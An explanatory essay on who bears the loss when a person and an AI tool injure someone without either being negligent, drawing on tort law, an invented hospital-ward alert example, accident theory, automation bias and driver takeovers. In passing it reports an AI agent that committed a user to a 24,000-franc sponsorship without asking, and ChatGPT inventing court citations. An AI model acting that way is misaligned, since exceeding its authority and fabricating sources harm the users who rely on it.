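# Harms from human-AI teams when neither the person nor the tool fell below a standard

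## What is a harm that no single party's negligence explains?

A human-AI team is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that share one task, whether the tool advises, acts under supervision or returns control partway through. On a hospital ward, for example, software monitors patients' readings and warns nurses when someone is getting worse. In a car, a driver-assistance system steers for a while and then returns control to the driver. When such a team injures somebody, lawyers and investigators usually look for a party at fault, either a careless person or a defective tool. An interaction harm is an injury caused by the combination of person and tool even though each, judged alone, met the standard that applied to it.

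The category matters because the injured person usually bears the loss. Under English law, "losses usually lie where they fall" unless someone was negligent or had promised a particular result, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, describes how faultless victims also bear the loss when a machine acts on its own and nobody can trace the harm to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user.

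Researchers use the term human-AI team loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five kinds of team and questions whether findings about one kind apply to another. Some researchers would not count a tool that only supports decisions as a teammate. The loose usage matters little for questions of liability, because the patient's injury is the same whether or not the tool counts as a teammate.

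### Negligence and the Hand test

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. A claimant has to prove four elements. The first is that the defendant owed a duty of care. A motorist owes care to other road users, and a doctor owes a patient the care that prevails in the profession. The second is breach, which means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the law expects of a reasonable person or firm in the circumstances. The third is that the breach caused the injury. Courts usually start with the but-for test, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), and consider whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They also consider whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. The fourth is damage of a sort the law recognises, and courts recognise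 a broken leg more readily than lost revenue. Interaction harms lack the second element, breach.

The best-known formula for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay off a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbormaster adjusted her mooring lines badly. The barges drifted off, a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke loose.

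Did his absence count against the barge's owner? In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand answered with some algebra. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the size of the resulting injury and B the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving a precaution out if

B < P × L.

Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges, it was fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and remarked that a bargee must not be confined to the barge.

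Suppose a hospital could remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $500,000 injury by adding a second check. The expected loss, P × L, is $500 a year, so under Hand's test leaving out the check is negligent if it costs $300 a year but not if it costs $800, even if the injury then happens. Courts seldom do this calculation. The American Law Institute's current restatement of the law, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, makes likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions the "primary factors" in a broader judgment about reasonable care. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, also argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. Under every version, some accidents cost too much to prevent and still happen when everyone has taken reasonable care. Economists call the cost of these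 accidents residual loss, and interaction harms are part of it.

### A three-part test

An injury is an interaction harm if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The person met the standard of care.
2. The tool met its specification and the standards for tools of its kind.
3. The harm would not have occurred without the combination of the two.

How many injuries occur without negligence by the person depends on how high courts set the standard of care. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers a driver who must take over suddenly from a partly automated car, and a doctor who ignores one alert among too many. Courts could require extraordinary attentiveness from anyone who uses such a tool, or they could hold that a reasonable person need not be more alert than the average person can be. Selbst thinks both positions are defensible. Fewer people will use the tools under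 the strict standard, while more injuries will go uncompensated under the lenient one. The same accident can therefore be negligence under the strict standard and an interaction harm under the lenient one.

The tool must meet an outside standard as well as its specification, because a developer could specify a poor tool and then build exactly that. The choice of outside standard is unsettled. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes calling an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than all the people and AI systems engaged in the same activity, taken together.

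Under this condition, an incident that Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes from the *New York Times* probably doesn't count as an interaction harm. A man asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps, to get him a speaking slot or at least some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao describes harms like this as the product of a joint human-AI trajectory, neither fully chosen by the user nor specifically foreseen by the developer. But either the agent broke its specification by committing money without asking, or the specification allowed it to, in which case the design looks deficient.

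The condition on the combination applies the but-for test to the pairing of person and tool instead of to one party's conduct. The natural comparison is with the same person doing the same job in the usual way, without the tool.

### The ward example

In this invented example, a hospital ward has 1,000 emergencies. Nurses working alone would miss 100 of them, and an AI warning tool working alone would also miss 100. The tool's misses are independent of the nurses', so it is as likely to miss a patient the nurses would catch as one they would miss. The example assumes that every patient whose emergency is missed dies, and it ignores false alarms.

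When the nurses work with the tool, they act on every flag, so they catch all 900 of the emergencies it flags. If they had kept checking the other patients as before, they would have caught 90 of the remaining 100. But because the tool is usually right, they have come to treat the lack of a flag as a sign that the patient is well, and they catch only 50 of those 100.

| | Emergencies | Nurses alone miss | Team misses |
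|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Tool stays silent | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

The team misses 50 emergencies, half as many as the 100 the nurses missed alone. Engineers who judge people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, would call the tool a success. The team saves 90 patients whom the nurses alone would have missed, but it loses 40 whom they would have caught. The other 10 patients it loses would have died anyway, assuming that the tool's silence never makes a nurse more alert.

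Interaction harm can therefore occur even in a team that is much safer on average. In the extreme case, nurses who stopped checking unflagged patients altogether would lose 100 patients, as many as before the tool arrived, but 90 of them would be different people.

The 40 deaths meet the three conditions if we accept the example's assumption about the nurses. The tool performed as specified. It also passes Diamantis's test, since it misses one emergency in ten, as do nurses working without it. The nurses meet the standard of care because the example assumes that any competent nurse would relax to the same degree after months with a reliable alarm. A court that held them to the old 90% would attribute the 40 deaths to negligence. The harm also depends on the combination, because the nurses would have caught these patients without the tool. The tool alone would have missed them too, but that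 does not explain the harm, since a tool that only gives warnings does no harm by staying silent unless somebody treats the silence as information.

The most obvious precaution is to switch the tool off, but no court applying the Hand test would require that, because it would save 40 patients and lose 90 others. A better precaution would be to have the nurses check unflagged patients as carefully as before. That could save the 40, but the nurses would have to look closely at every unflagged patient, and most of those patients have nothing wrong with them. Whether the law would require this depends on how much nursing time it would take and what else the nurses would have done with that time.

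Selbst concludes that no theory of negligence assigns liability to someone who could not have prevented the harm by taking more care. AI may therefore reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people it still injures unable to recover damages. On the ward, nobody can tell which of the 50 families belong to the 40, and any one family has a four in five chance of being among them.

### Harms that look similar

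Some harms that seem to come from the interaction result from one party's negligence that nobody has found yet. Suppose the developer's trials had shown that nurses' checking fell by almost half, and the developer told no one. Or suppose the hospital knew that a cheap change to the screen would have kept the nurses alert, and did nothing. In either case someone skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented, and the 40 deaths resulted from ordinary negligence. Momentary lapses can also be negligent. Selbst cites the legal scholar Mark Grady's point that negligence law requires "perfect compliance". A nurse who forgets one check that she normally makes is in breach, even though every nurse forgets sometimes.

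Courts can also find negligence where there was none. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, warns that when nobody can reconstruct why an AI system failed, courts may rely on hindsight and infer from the accident itself that someone must have omitted a precaution. The safeguard is to require a specific precaution that a careful party would have taken beforehand. Such a precaution is often easy to identify. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao also discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A person and a tool produced that brief together, but looking up the cases would have exposed the problem, and the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers.

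Several small negligences can also add up to one large loss, as they did when the *Anna C* sank. The deckhand and the harbormaster mishandled the lines, and the bargee was away without excuse. The Second Circuit had a routine way to divide the damages for the sinking, and split them in thirds among the tug's owner, the harbormaster's employer and the barge's owner. The combined faults explained that loss, whereas no one was at fault for the harm to the 40 patients.

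Plain bad luck is a separate case. Ten of the patients on the ward die whether or not the hospital buys the tool, because the nurses would have missed them and the software misses them too. Their families lose just as much, but pairing the nurses with the tool did not change whether these patients died.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Matthias (2004) discusses a related problem in *The responsibility gap*, starting from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. Ordinarily, the operator answers for the consequences of using a machine unless it fails to run as its manufacturer specified, in which case the manufacturer does. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from images of the ground it has crossed and then drives into a hole. No operator steered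 it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acquired the relevant experience on Mars. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

The same 40 patients on the ward would die even if the tool followed fixed rules and came with a published error rate. Under Matthias's ordinary rule, the operator would be responsible because the tool ran as specified, but the nurses also took reasonable care.

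Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the older problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the point to oil spills and bank failures, where even the errors that investigators can trace to individuals seem small compared with the damage. He proposes putting named people in charge of finding and correcting flaws in an organisation's design, so that someone can be blamed if they fail. In most of his cases, however, many people did something wrong. An interaction harm may involve one nurse and one program, neither of which fell below a standard, and the question is more about who should bear the loss than whom to blame.

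An interaction harm is also different from a liability gap, which the Law Commission of England and Wales, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, describes as a situation where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. Someone might still have to pay for the harm to the 40 patients under strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, or under enterprise liability, which charges a business for the harms its activity typically causes. Some lawyers think the gap is "more theoretical than real", a view the Law Gazette included in its report on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's work. Whether they are right depends partly on how often real accidents meet the three conditions, which we can't learn from an invented ward.

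## How can a sound tool and a competent person make an unsafe team?

The nurses on the invented ward were as skilled after the tool arrived as before, but the tool had changed their job. They caught only half of the emergencies it missed, when before they would have caught nine in ten. Engineers have had a theory of why this happens since the early 1980s, when the machines were mostly control-room computers.

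### The pair as one system

In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) argued that engineers cannot understand a person and a machine working together by studying each alone and adding up the results. An operator works from a mental model of the machine. The machine also contains what they call an image of the operator, meaning the assumptions its designers built in about who will use it and how. A nurse might expect the warning tool to go off when a patient is in trouble, while the tool's designers might have assumed that the nurse would keep checking every patient. Both assumptions are slightly wrong, and nobody would discover either error by examining the nurse or the software alone.

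The name "cognitive systems engineering" caused some confusion. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes Hollnagel as saying that it could mean either ordinary systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, in which the person and the machine are designed as one system. He and Woods had always intended the second meaning, and they called their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*.

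If the person and the tool work as a single unit, a designer cannot move one task to the machine and expect the rest of the person's work to stay the same. Many designers have assumed they can. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines each do well, and later engineers used lists like his to divide up jobs. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, criticises this approach as substitution. It also criticises a "left-over strategy", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining work is often watching the machine. The federation has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its point also applies to hospital wards, where the leftover work is easy to measure.

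Suppose 20,000 patients pass through the ward while the 1,000 emergencies occur. Before the tool arrived, one patient in 20 had an emergency. Once the tool has flagged 900 of them, 19,100 patients are left without a flag (still ignoring false alarms), and 100 of those, or one in 191, have an emergency. Someone who looks closely at an unflagged patient is now almost ten times less likely to find an emergency.

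In the Hand test's terms, the tool has cut P, the probability of harm, by about nine-tenths for each unflagged patient. A close look still takes as many minutes as before, and the loss if the patient dies is unchanged. A nurse who checks unflagged patients less closely may therefore be responding sensibly to the lower risk.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a related conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of a reactor's core melted. Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal* that the accident required four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

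Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" here means built into the system, and such accidents can still be very rare. He thinks they threaten systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. Tight coupling means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

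Perrow writes that in the purest case "no one did anything seriously wrong", whether designer, manager or operator. This sounds a lot like an interaction harm. AHRQ's *Normal accidents*, a summary by the US federal agency for healthcare quality, adds that hospitals have both dangerous properties.

But the ward case resembles Perrow's accidents less than it first appears to. His accidents begin with failures, however small, while the tool on the ward always performs to its specification. The 40 deaths also require very little complexity, since they involve one program and one nurse, and nothing cascades. Three Mile Island is not a clear example of harm without fault either, because Perrow remarks that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He also thinks that accidents in which a component fails are preventable and vastly more common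 than system accidents. His theory therefore gives some reason to expect harm without serious fault, but not to expect much of it.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen even when nothing fails. Her clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents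 escaped into the air.

Every part met its specification, and Leveson concludes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that more reliable parts would not have helped. She distinguishes reliability, the probability that a part meets its specification, from safety, which depends on how the parts interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but has to consider the plant around it to judge whether it is safe. She classes the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander the same way, because their components also met their requirements.

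Slides by Leveson describe an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in which software blocked the pilot from using the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the ground. The software was designed to prevent their use in the air. The plane was hydroplaning on a wet runway, and the software wrongly classified it as still flying based on the sensor readings.

Some of these accidents may still have involved negligence. Somebody decided that the reactor's computer should freeze the controls during any fault, and a reviewer might have spotted the problem by working through what would happen just after the catalyst went in. Leveson describes such accidents as errors in the design of the system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Perrow too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity.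 Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or add interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions. They don't have to foresee every route to disaster, because some safeguards, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

If a cheap interlock would have prevented the accident, the designer who left it out was negligent under the Hand test. Ordinary negligence by whoever wrote the specification therefore causes some accidents in which no part failed, so there are fewer interaction harms than accidents of the kind Leveson describes.

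### Could such theories explain any accident?

If an accident needs no broken part, an analyst can probably find a bad interaction behind every accident after it happens. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, identify two reasons nobody can refute Perrow's theory. A long safe record doesn't count against it, because the accident may still be coming. And whether an accident was "normal" depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) raises a similar problem with the term "automation failure", which becomes less useful as the boundary widens.

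A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how freely an analyst can choose which cause of an accident to emphasise. The pilot of an American Airlines 757 wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R. He typed R into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the pilot went from his plan to what he typed. For example, the pilot did not verify the course change, the computer did not warn him that the beacon was not the nearest one, the airline did not train its crews on duplicate names, and there was no international standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, and she thinks that choosing one may reveal more about the analyst than about the crash.

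Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, is less worried by this. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he points out that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes, including the victim coming to work that day, and that the useful ones are those somebody could have controlled. His complaint about Perrow is different. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he finds that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are too vague to settle which ones.

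It is hard to argue both that the theory explains everything and that it explains almost nothing. Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. By excluding them, he answers the first criticism but concedes much of the second, which is Hopkins's.

Another reply is to test the theory on many plants at once. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that researchers had published very few tests since Perrow's book came out in 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its record of accidental releases of hazardous substances.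 Wolf treats scarce resources as a source of tight coupling. This evidence concerns accident rates and avoids the problem of hindsight. However, Wolf suggests that managers create tight coupling through their budgets, and a manager who cuts a safety budget too far may well be negligent.

A more direct reply for a human-AI team is to name the dangerous quantities in advance and then measure them. On the ward, the theory that the tool changes the nurses' job would be wrong if nurses still caught 90% of the emergencies the tool didn't flag, which could easily have happened.

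### How each side comes to rely on the other

Mutual over-reliance can begin with two correct measurements. Suppose the developer knows that its tool catches 90% of emergencies and that nurses on ordinary wards also catch 90%. The developer treats the nurses as a backstop and, because the tool's misses are unrelated to theirs, expects the team to miss 10% of 10%, or 10 emergencies in 1,000.

This expectation affects what the developer builds. A better sensor might halve the tool's misses from 100 to 50 per 1,000 emergencies. If nurses catch nine-tenths of what the tool misses, the sensor saves only 5 lives per 1,000 emergencies, and the developer might reasonably decide that it costs too much. But if nurses actually catch only half, the sensor saves 25, and a developer who expected them to catch nine-tenths has undervalued it by a factor of five.

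Meanwhile the nurses learn that the tool is good. They have other work to do, and close looks at unflagged patients almost always find nothing, so they look less closely. Very little happens to correct them. A nurse who cares for 400 unflagged patients in a year will see about two emergencies among them and miss one. She might blame bad luck for the miss, perhaps correctly. The developer may learn even less if its records cover only flagged patients.

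Each side's assumption is reasonable given the other's usual performance. But researchers measured the nurses' 90% on wards without the tool, and that figure went out of date once nurses began to use it. The nurses are right that the tool catches 90%, though they may relax too much because of it.

The developer's position gets harder to defend as the mechanism becomes better known. Hollnagel and Woods wrote about the machine's image of its operator more than forty years ago. A developer who still assumes that a nurse with an alarm will behave like a nurse without one has arguably skipped a precaution by not testing the nurse and the alarm together. The ward example holds only if reasonable developers do not yet run such trials, or if the trials would not have led to a precaution worth taking.

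### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call what happens to the nurses complacency or automation bias. Complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it usually works, and automation bias is giving its output too much weight in a decision. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. The 40 deaths on the ward come from errors of omission.

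Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse with six patients, a medicine round and a ringing telephone is in roughly that position. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

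The ward example assumed that any competent nurse would relax to the same degree. That assumption is at least plausible if, as these findings suggest, experts relax too and training doesn't stop them. The findings also make it easier to fault a hospital that relies on a memo telling staff to stay alert, since it should know that the memo probably won't work.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticize complacency as a folk model. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, and that it cannot be falsified. Complacency is used to explain why someone missed a failure, but the missed failure is also the evidence that the person was complacent.

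Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by recording how often people check the machine instead of inferring complacency from a miss. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a strict version of this approach, in which an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal monitor with the same workload would. Even an ideal monitor misses things because she has to divide her time. If the best schedule for the ward's nurses involves looking less closely at unflagged patients, nurses who follow it are neither complacent nor careless, even though some of their patients will die.

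The effect of rare errors is easy to exaggerate. Rarer errors make each miss harder to catch, but they reduce the number of deaths as long as nurses act on the tool's flags. The usual worry, as stated in slides from a NASA lecture, is that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. A tool that catches 99% of emergencies leaves 10 of them among 19,010 unflagged patients, or one in 1,901, and nurses would be very unlikely to stay alert for those. Even if they stop looking and miss all 10, the team misses 10 emergencies in 1,000, compared with 50 for the team with the 90% tool. Nine of the 10 patients would have lived under the old system, so interaction harms fall from 40 to 9. The harder problem arises when someone has to take over from the machine quickly, with rusty skills and little idea of what it was doing.

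### Why 90% and 90% do not make 99%

The developer forecast 10 misses by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates. Each detector misses 10% of emergencies, so together they would miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and catch 99%. This calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent and that either detector can trigger action by itself.

Take independence first. Let ρ be the correlation between the two detectors' misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if both always miss the same patients. For two detectors that each miss 10%, the probability that both miss is

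0.01 + 0.09ρ.

If staff act only when both detectors agree, the probability of catching an emergency is 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation of misses | Caught if either can trigger action | Caught if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

If a nurse and a tool each miss 10% of emergencies and either can call a doctor, the team misses 1% when their misses are independent and 2.8% when their misses have a modest correlation of 0.2. If the hospital instead requires both to agree before anyone calls a doctor, the team catches fewer emergencies than either would alone, unless they miss exactly the same ones.

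Hospitals might still require agreement to reduce false alarms. Suppose each detector also raises a false alarm, independently, for 10% of the 19,000 patients who are well. Staff would respond to 3,610 false alarms if either detector could trigger action, but 190 if both had to agree.

A person and a tool often miss the same problems because they use the same information. If a sensor slips off a patient's finger, the software and the nurse reading the screen get the same bad number. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants used an automated alarm to help them watch a system for abnormal states while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The alarm and the person had the same, partly overlapping, or separate information. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair became at telling abnormal states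 from normal ones. The alarm did not always help more than it hurt, especially when the overlap was large, which the experimenters thought was probably more typical of real life.

Safety engineers face the same difficulty when they stack up barriers. Hopkins notes that if barriers were independent and each rarely failed, all of them would almost never fail together, but in practice they often depend on each other. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. One finding was that complicated automation can hide links between systems, so that a backup and the thing it backs up can behave like a single point of failure.

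On the ward, the tool and the nurses had no such link at first. Reliance created one, because nurses now look less carefully at exactly the patients the tool has missed. The team's 5% miss rate is what two 90% detectors would produce if their misses had a correlation of about 0.44. An engineer who compared the tool's errors with the nurses' errors from before they relied on it would find a correlation of zero.

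### False alarms and dismissed flags

So far the nurses have acted on every flag. Now suppose the tool also flags 10% of the 19,000 patients who are well. That adds 1,900 false alarms to the 900 correct flags, so about two flags in three are false. The nurses get tired of the false alarms and begin to dismiss some flags without a proper look. They dismiss 54 of the correct flags (6%) this way, and nobody checks those patients again in time.

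The team now misses 104 patients, 50 without a flag and 54 with one, compared with 100 for nurses alone. The tool and the nurses each catch 90% of emergencies on their own, but together they do slightly worse than the nurses did by themselves.

The general formula is short. Let m be the share of emergencies that the tool misses, r the share of those that the nurses miss too, and d the share of correct flags that the nurses dismiss. The team's miss rate is

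m × r + (1 − m) × d.

With m = 0.1, r = 0.5 and d = 0.06, this gives 0.104. The table shows how many of the 1,000 emergencies the team misses for other values of r and d.

| | No correct flags dismissed | 3% dismissed | 6% dismissed | 10% dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses miss 10% of unflagged emergencies | 10 | 37 | 64 | 100 |
| Nurses miss 50% | 50 | 77 | 104 | 140 |
| Nurses miss all | 100 | 127 | 154 | 190 |

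Small changes in d matter a lot because d applies to 900 patients, while r applies to only 100. If the nurses miss half of the unflagged emergencies, the tool stops being worth having once they dismiss about 5.6% of correct flags.

The total of 104 also doesn't show how many patients' outcomes changed. If nurses are equally likely to dismiss a flag whether they would once have caught the patient or missed them, about 89 of the 104 who die would have lived on the old ward. The tool saves about 85 others who would have died there.

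The 54 new deaths fit the definition of interaction harms less well than the 40 do. About a third of the flags on this ward are right, and that chance of an emergency easily justifies a few minutes at the bedside. A nurse who skips the visit has probably failed the Hand test, unless she had several other flags to deal with at the same moment. Her case would be better if only one flag in a hundred were right. A court would also have a record of the flag, which would make the lapse easy to see.

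### Where to set the alarm

The developer could reduce the false alarms by making the tool less sensitive, but it would then miss more emergencies. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. A detector has to tell signals, such as emergencies, from noise, such as harmless changes in a patient's pulse. Its accuracy is how well it separates the two, and its threshold is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies and produces more false alarms, but doesn't change the detector's accuracy. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) explains that researchers can apply the same measures to a person, a machine or the two together.

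Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used the theory to analyse a person who monitors a process with the help of an automated alarm. They treated the person and the alarm as two noisy, partly correlated channels and calculated how well the pair would do. They showed that the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. The best threshold for the pair depends on how the person responds to alarms, and therefore on how much other work that person has.

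Suppose the developer of the ward's tool raises the threshold so that it catches 850 emergencies instead of 900. If signals and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, as the standard version of the theory assumes, false alarms fall from 1,900 to about 1,200. Suppose also that the nurses, with fewer alarms to answer, dismiss only 2% of the correct flags and so miss 17 patients. They also miss half of the 150 patients without a flag, which is 75. The team then misses 92 emergencies in total, down from 104, even though the tool catches fewer.

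A hospital comparing two products by their detection rates would buy the other one. A regulator who tested only the software, or a court that asked which tool met the higher standard, might also favor it.

Other fixes have side effects too. The NASA slides recommend transparency, or showing people what the automation is doing, to reduce the trouble when it fails. But Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research in several fields, warn that detailed explanations can overload users and reinforce automation bias. Woods reports tests in which an AI's explanations did not improve joint performance. It would be hard to call a hospital negligent for omitting a remedy on which specialists disagree, though it might be easier if the hospital had omitted a quieter alarm that was shown to work.

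### What separate tests leave out

A bench test of the software measures m, the tool's miss rate, along with its false alarms. A study of nurses on an ordinary ward measures how many emergencies they miss unaided. Both results can be accurate and still give no estimate of these quantities:

- r, the share of the tool's misses that nurses also miss once they are used to it
- d, the share of correct flags that they dismiss
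- how r and d change with workload, with the number of false alarms and over months of use

Only a trial of the person and tool together can show how well they work as a team. Woods recommends "joint activity testing", in which researchers disrupt a task and observe how well people and software coordinate. He reports that in such tests, AI assistance helped with some problems and did harm with others as their difficulty varied. An average score would hide that difference.

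Joint trials need a great many patients. To estimate r, researchers need emergencies that the tool misses, and on the ward those occur once in 200 patients. A trial with 2,000 patients would contain about ten. If the nurses missed five of them, the true value of r could be anywhere from about 20% to about 80%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% would take about 20,000 patients, all on wards where the nurses had already used the tool long enough to relax.

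## Why do handoffs from machine to human fail?

In a handoff, a machine passes control to a person, as when a driver has to take over a moving car that has been steering itself, often within seconds. The nurses on the invented ward face no such transfer because they stay in charge of their patients throughout. The machine nears the limit of what it can do, detects the limit and alerts the person, who has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the machine and the person both perform normally.

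The driver's role before a handoff depends on the car's level of automation, on a scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, and the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals.

### Reaching the limit

A machine can warn only of limits it detects. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) note in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that the edge of a system's design range can be hard to detect. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two Level 2 cars on a closed track in China. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box in its path, and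 the test driver had to swerve without receiving a request to take over. Two fatal crashes of Ford cars using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system also involved stationary vehicles.

A machine can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. Suppose a front tyre slowly loses air and pulls a car to the left. The lane-keeping system steers further and further to the right, so the driver sees the car going straight. When the system reaches the limit of its correction, it switches off and the car veers left, without the early signs that a person holding the wheel would have felt. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes like this and fail obviously.

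### Alerts and mode confusion

In Li's tests, when cars drifted out of their lane on fast bends, the warning sounded between 0.47 and 0.79 seconds before they crossed the line. The lane-keeping function switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so a driver could easily assume that the car was correcting its course when it had just stopped steering.

Handoffs can fail because of mode confusion, in which a person acts as if the machine were in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline cockpits in the 1990s, where pilots lost track of what the automation was doing, partly because it could change modes without a command from them. The problem could recur in electric aircraft that take off vertically. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues discuss a "hover" mode for these aircraft.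 One version would engage by itself below a certain ground speed, and they warn that some versions may reduce the pilot's awareness and ability to intervene.

Li and colleagues also reconstruct a crash from October 2022. A car on Level 2 assistance took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before the crash and its speed control switched off 0.65 seconds later, and the car gave no warning of either. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before impact, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

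The driver acted 1.65 seconds after the car stopped steering, faster than the average takeover in experiments. But someone watching the road might have noticed earlier that the car was not slowing for the exit. UN rules on driver assistance also leave responsibility with the driver. Li and colleagues blame over-reliance as well as the missing warning. The driver, the manufacturer or both may well have been negligent.

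### The ironies of automation

Designers leave people to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's central irony is that taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of what is happening, but automation erodes both.

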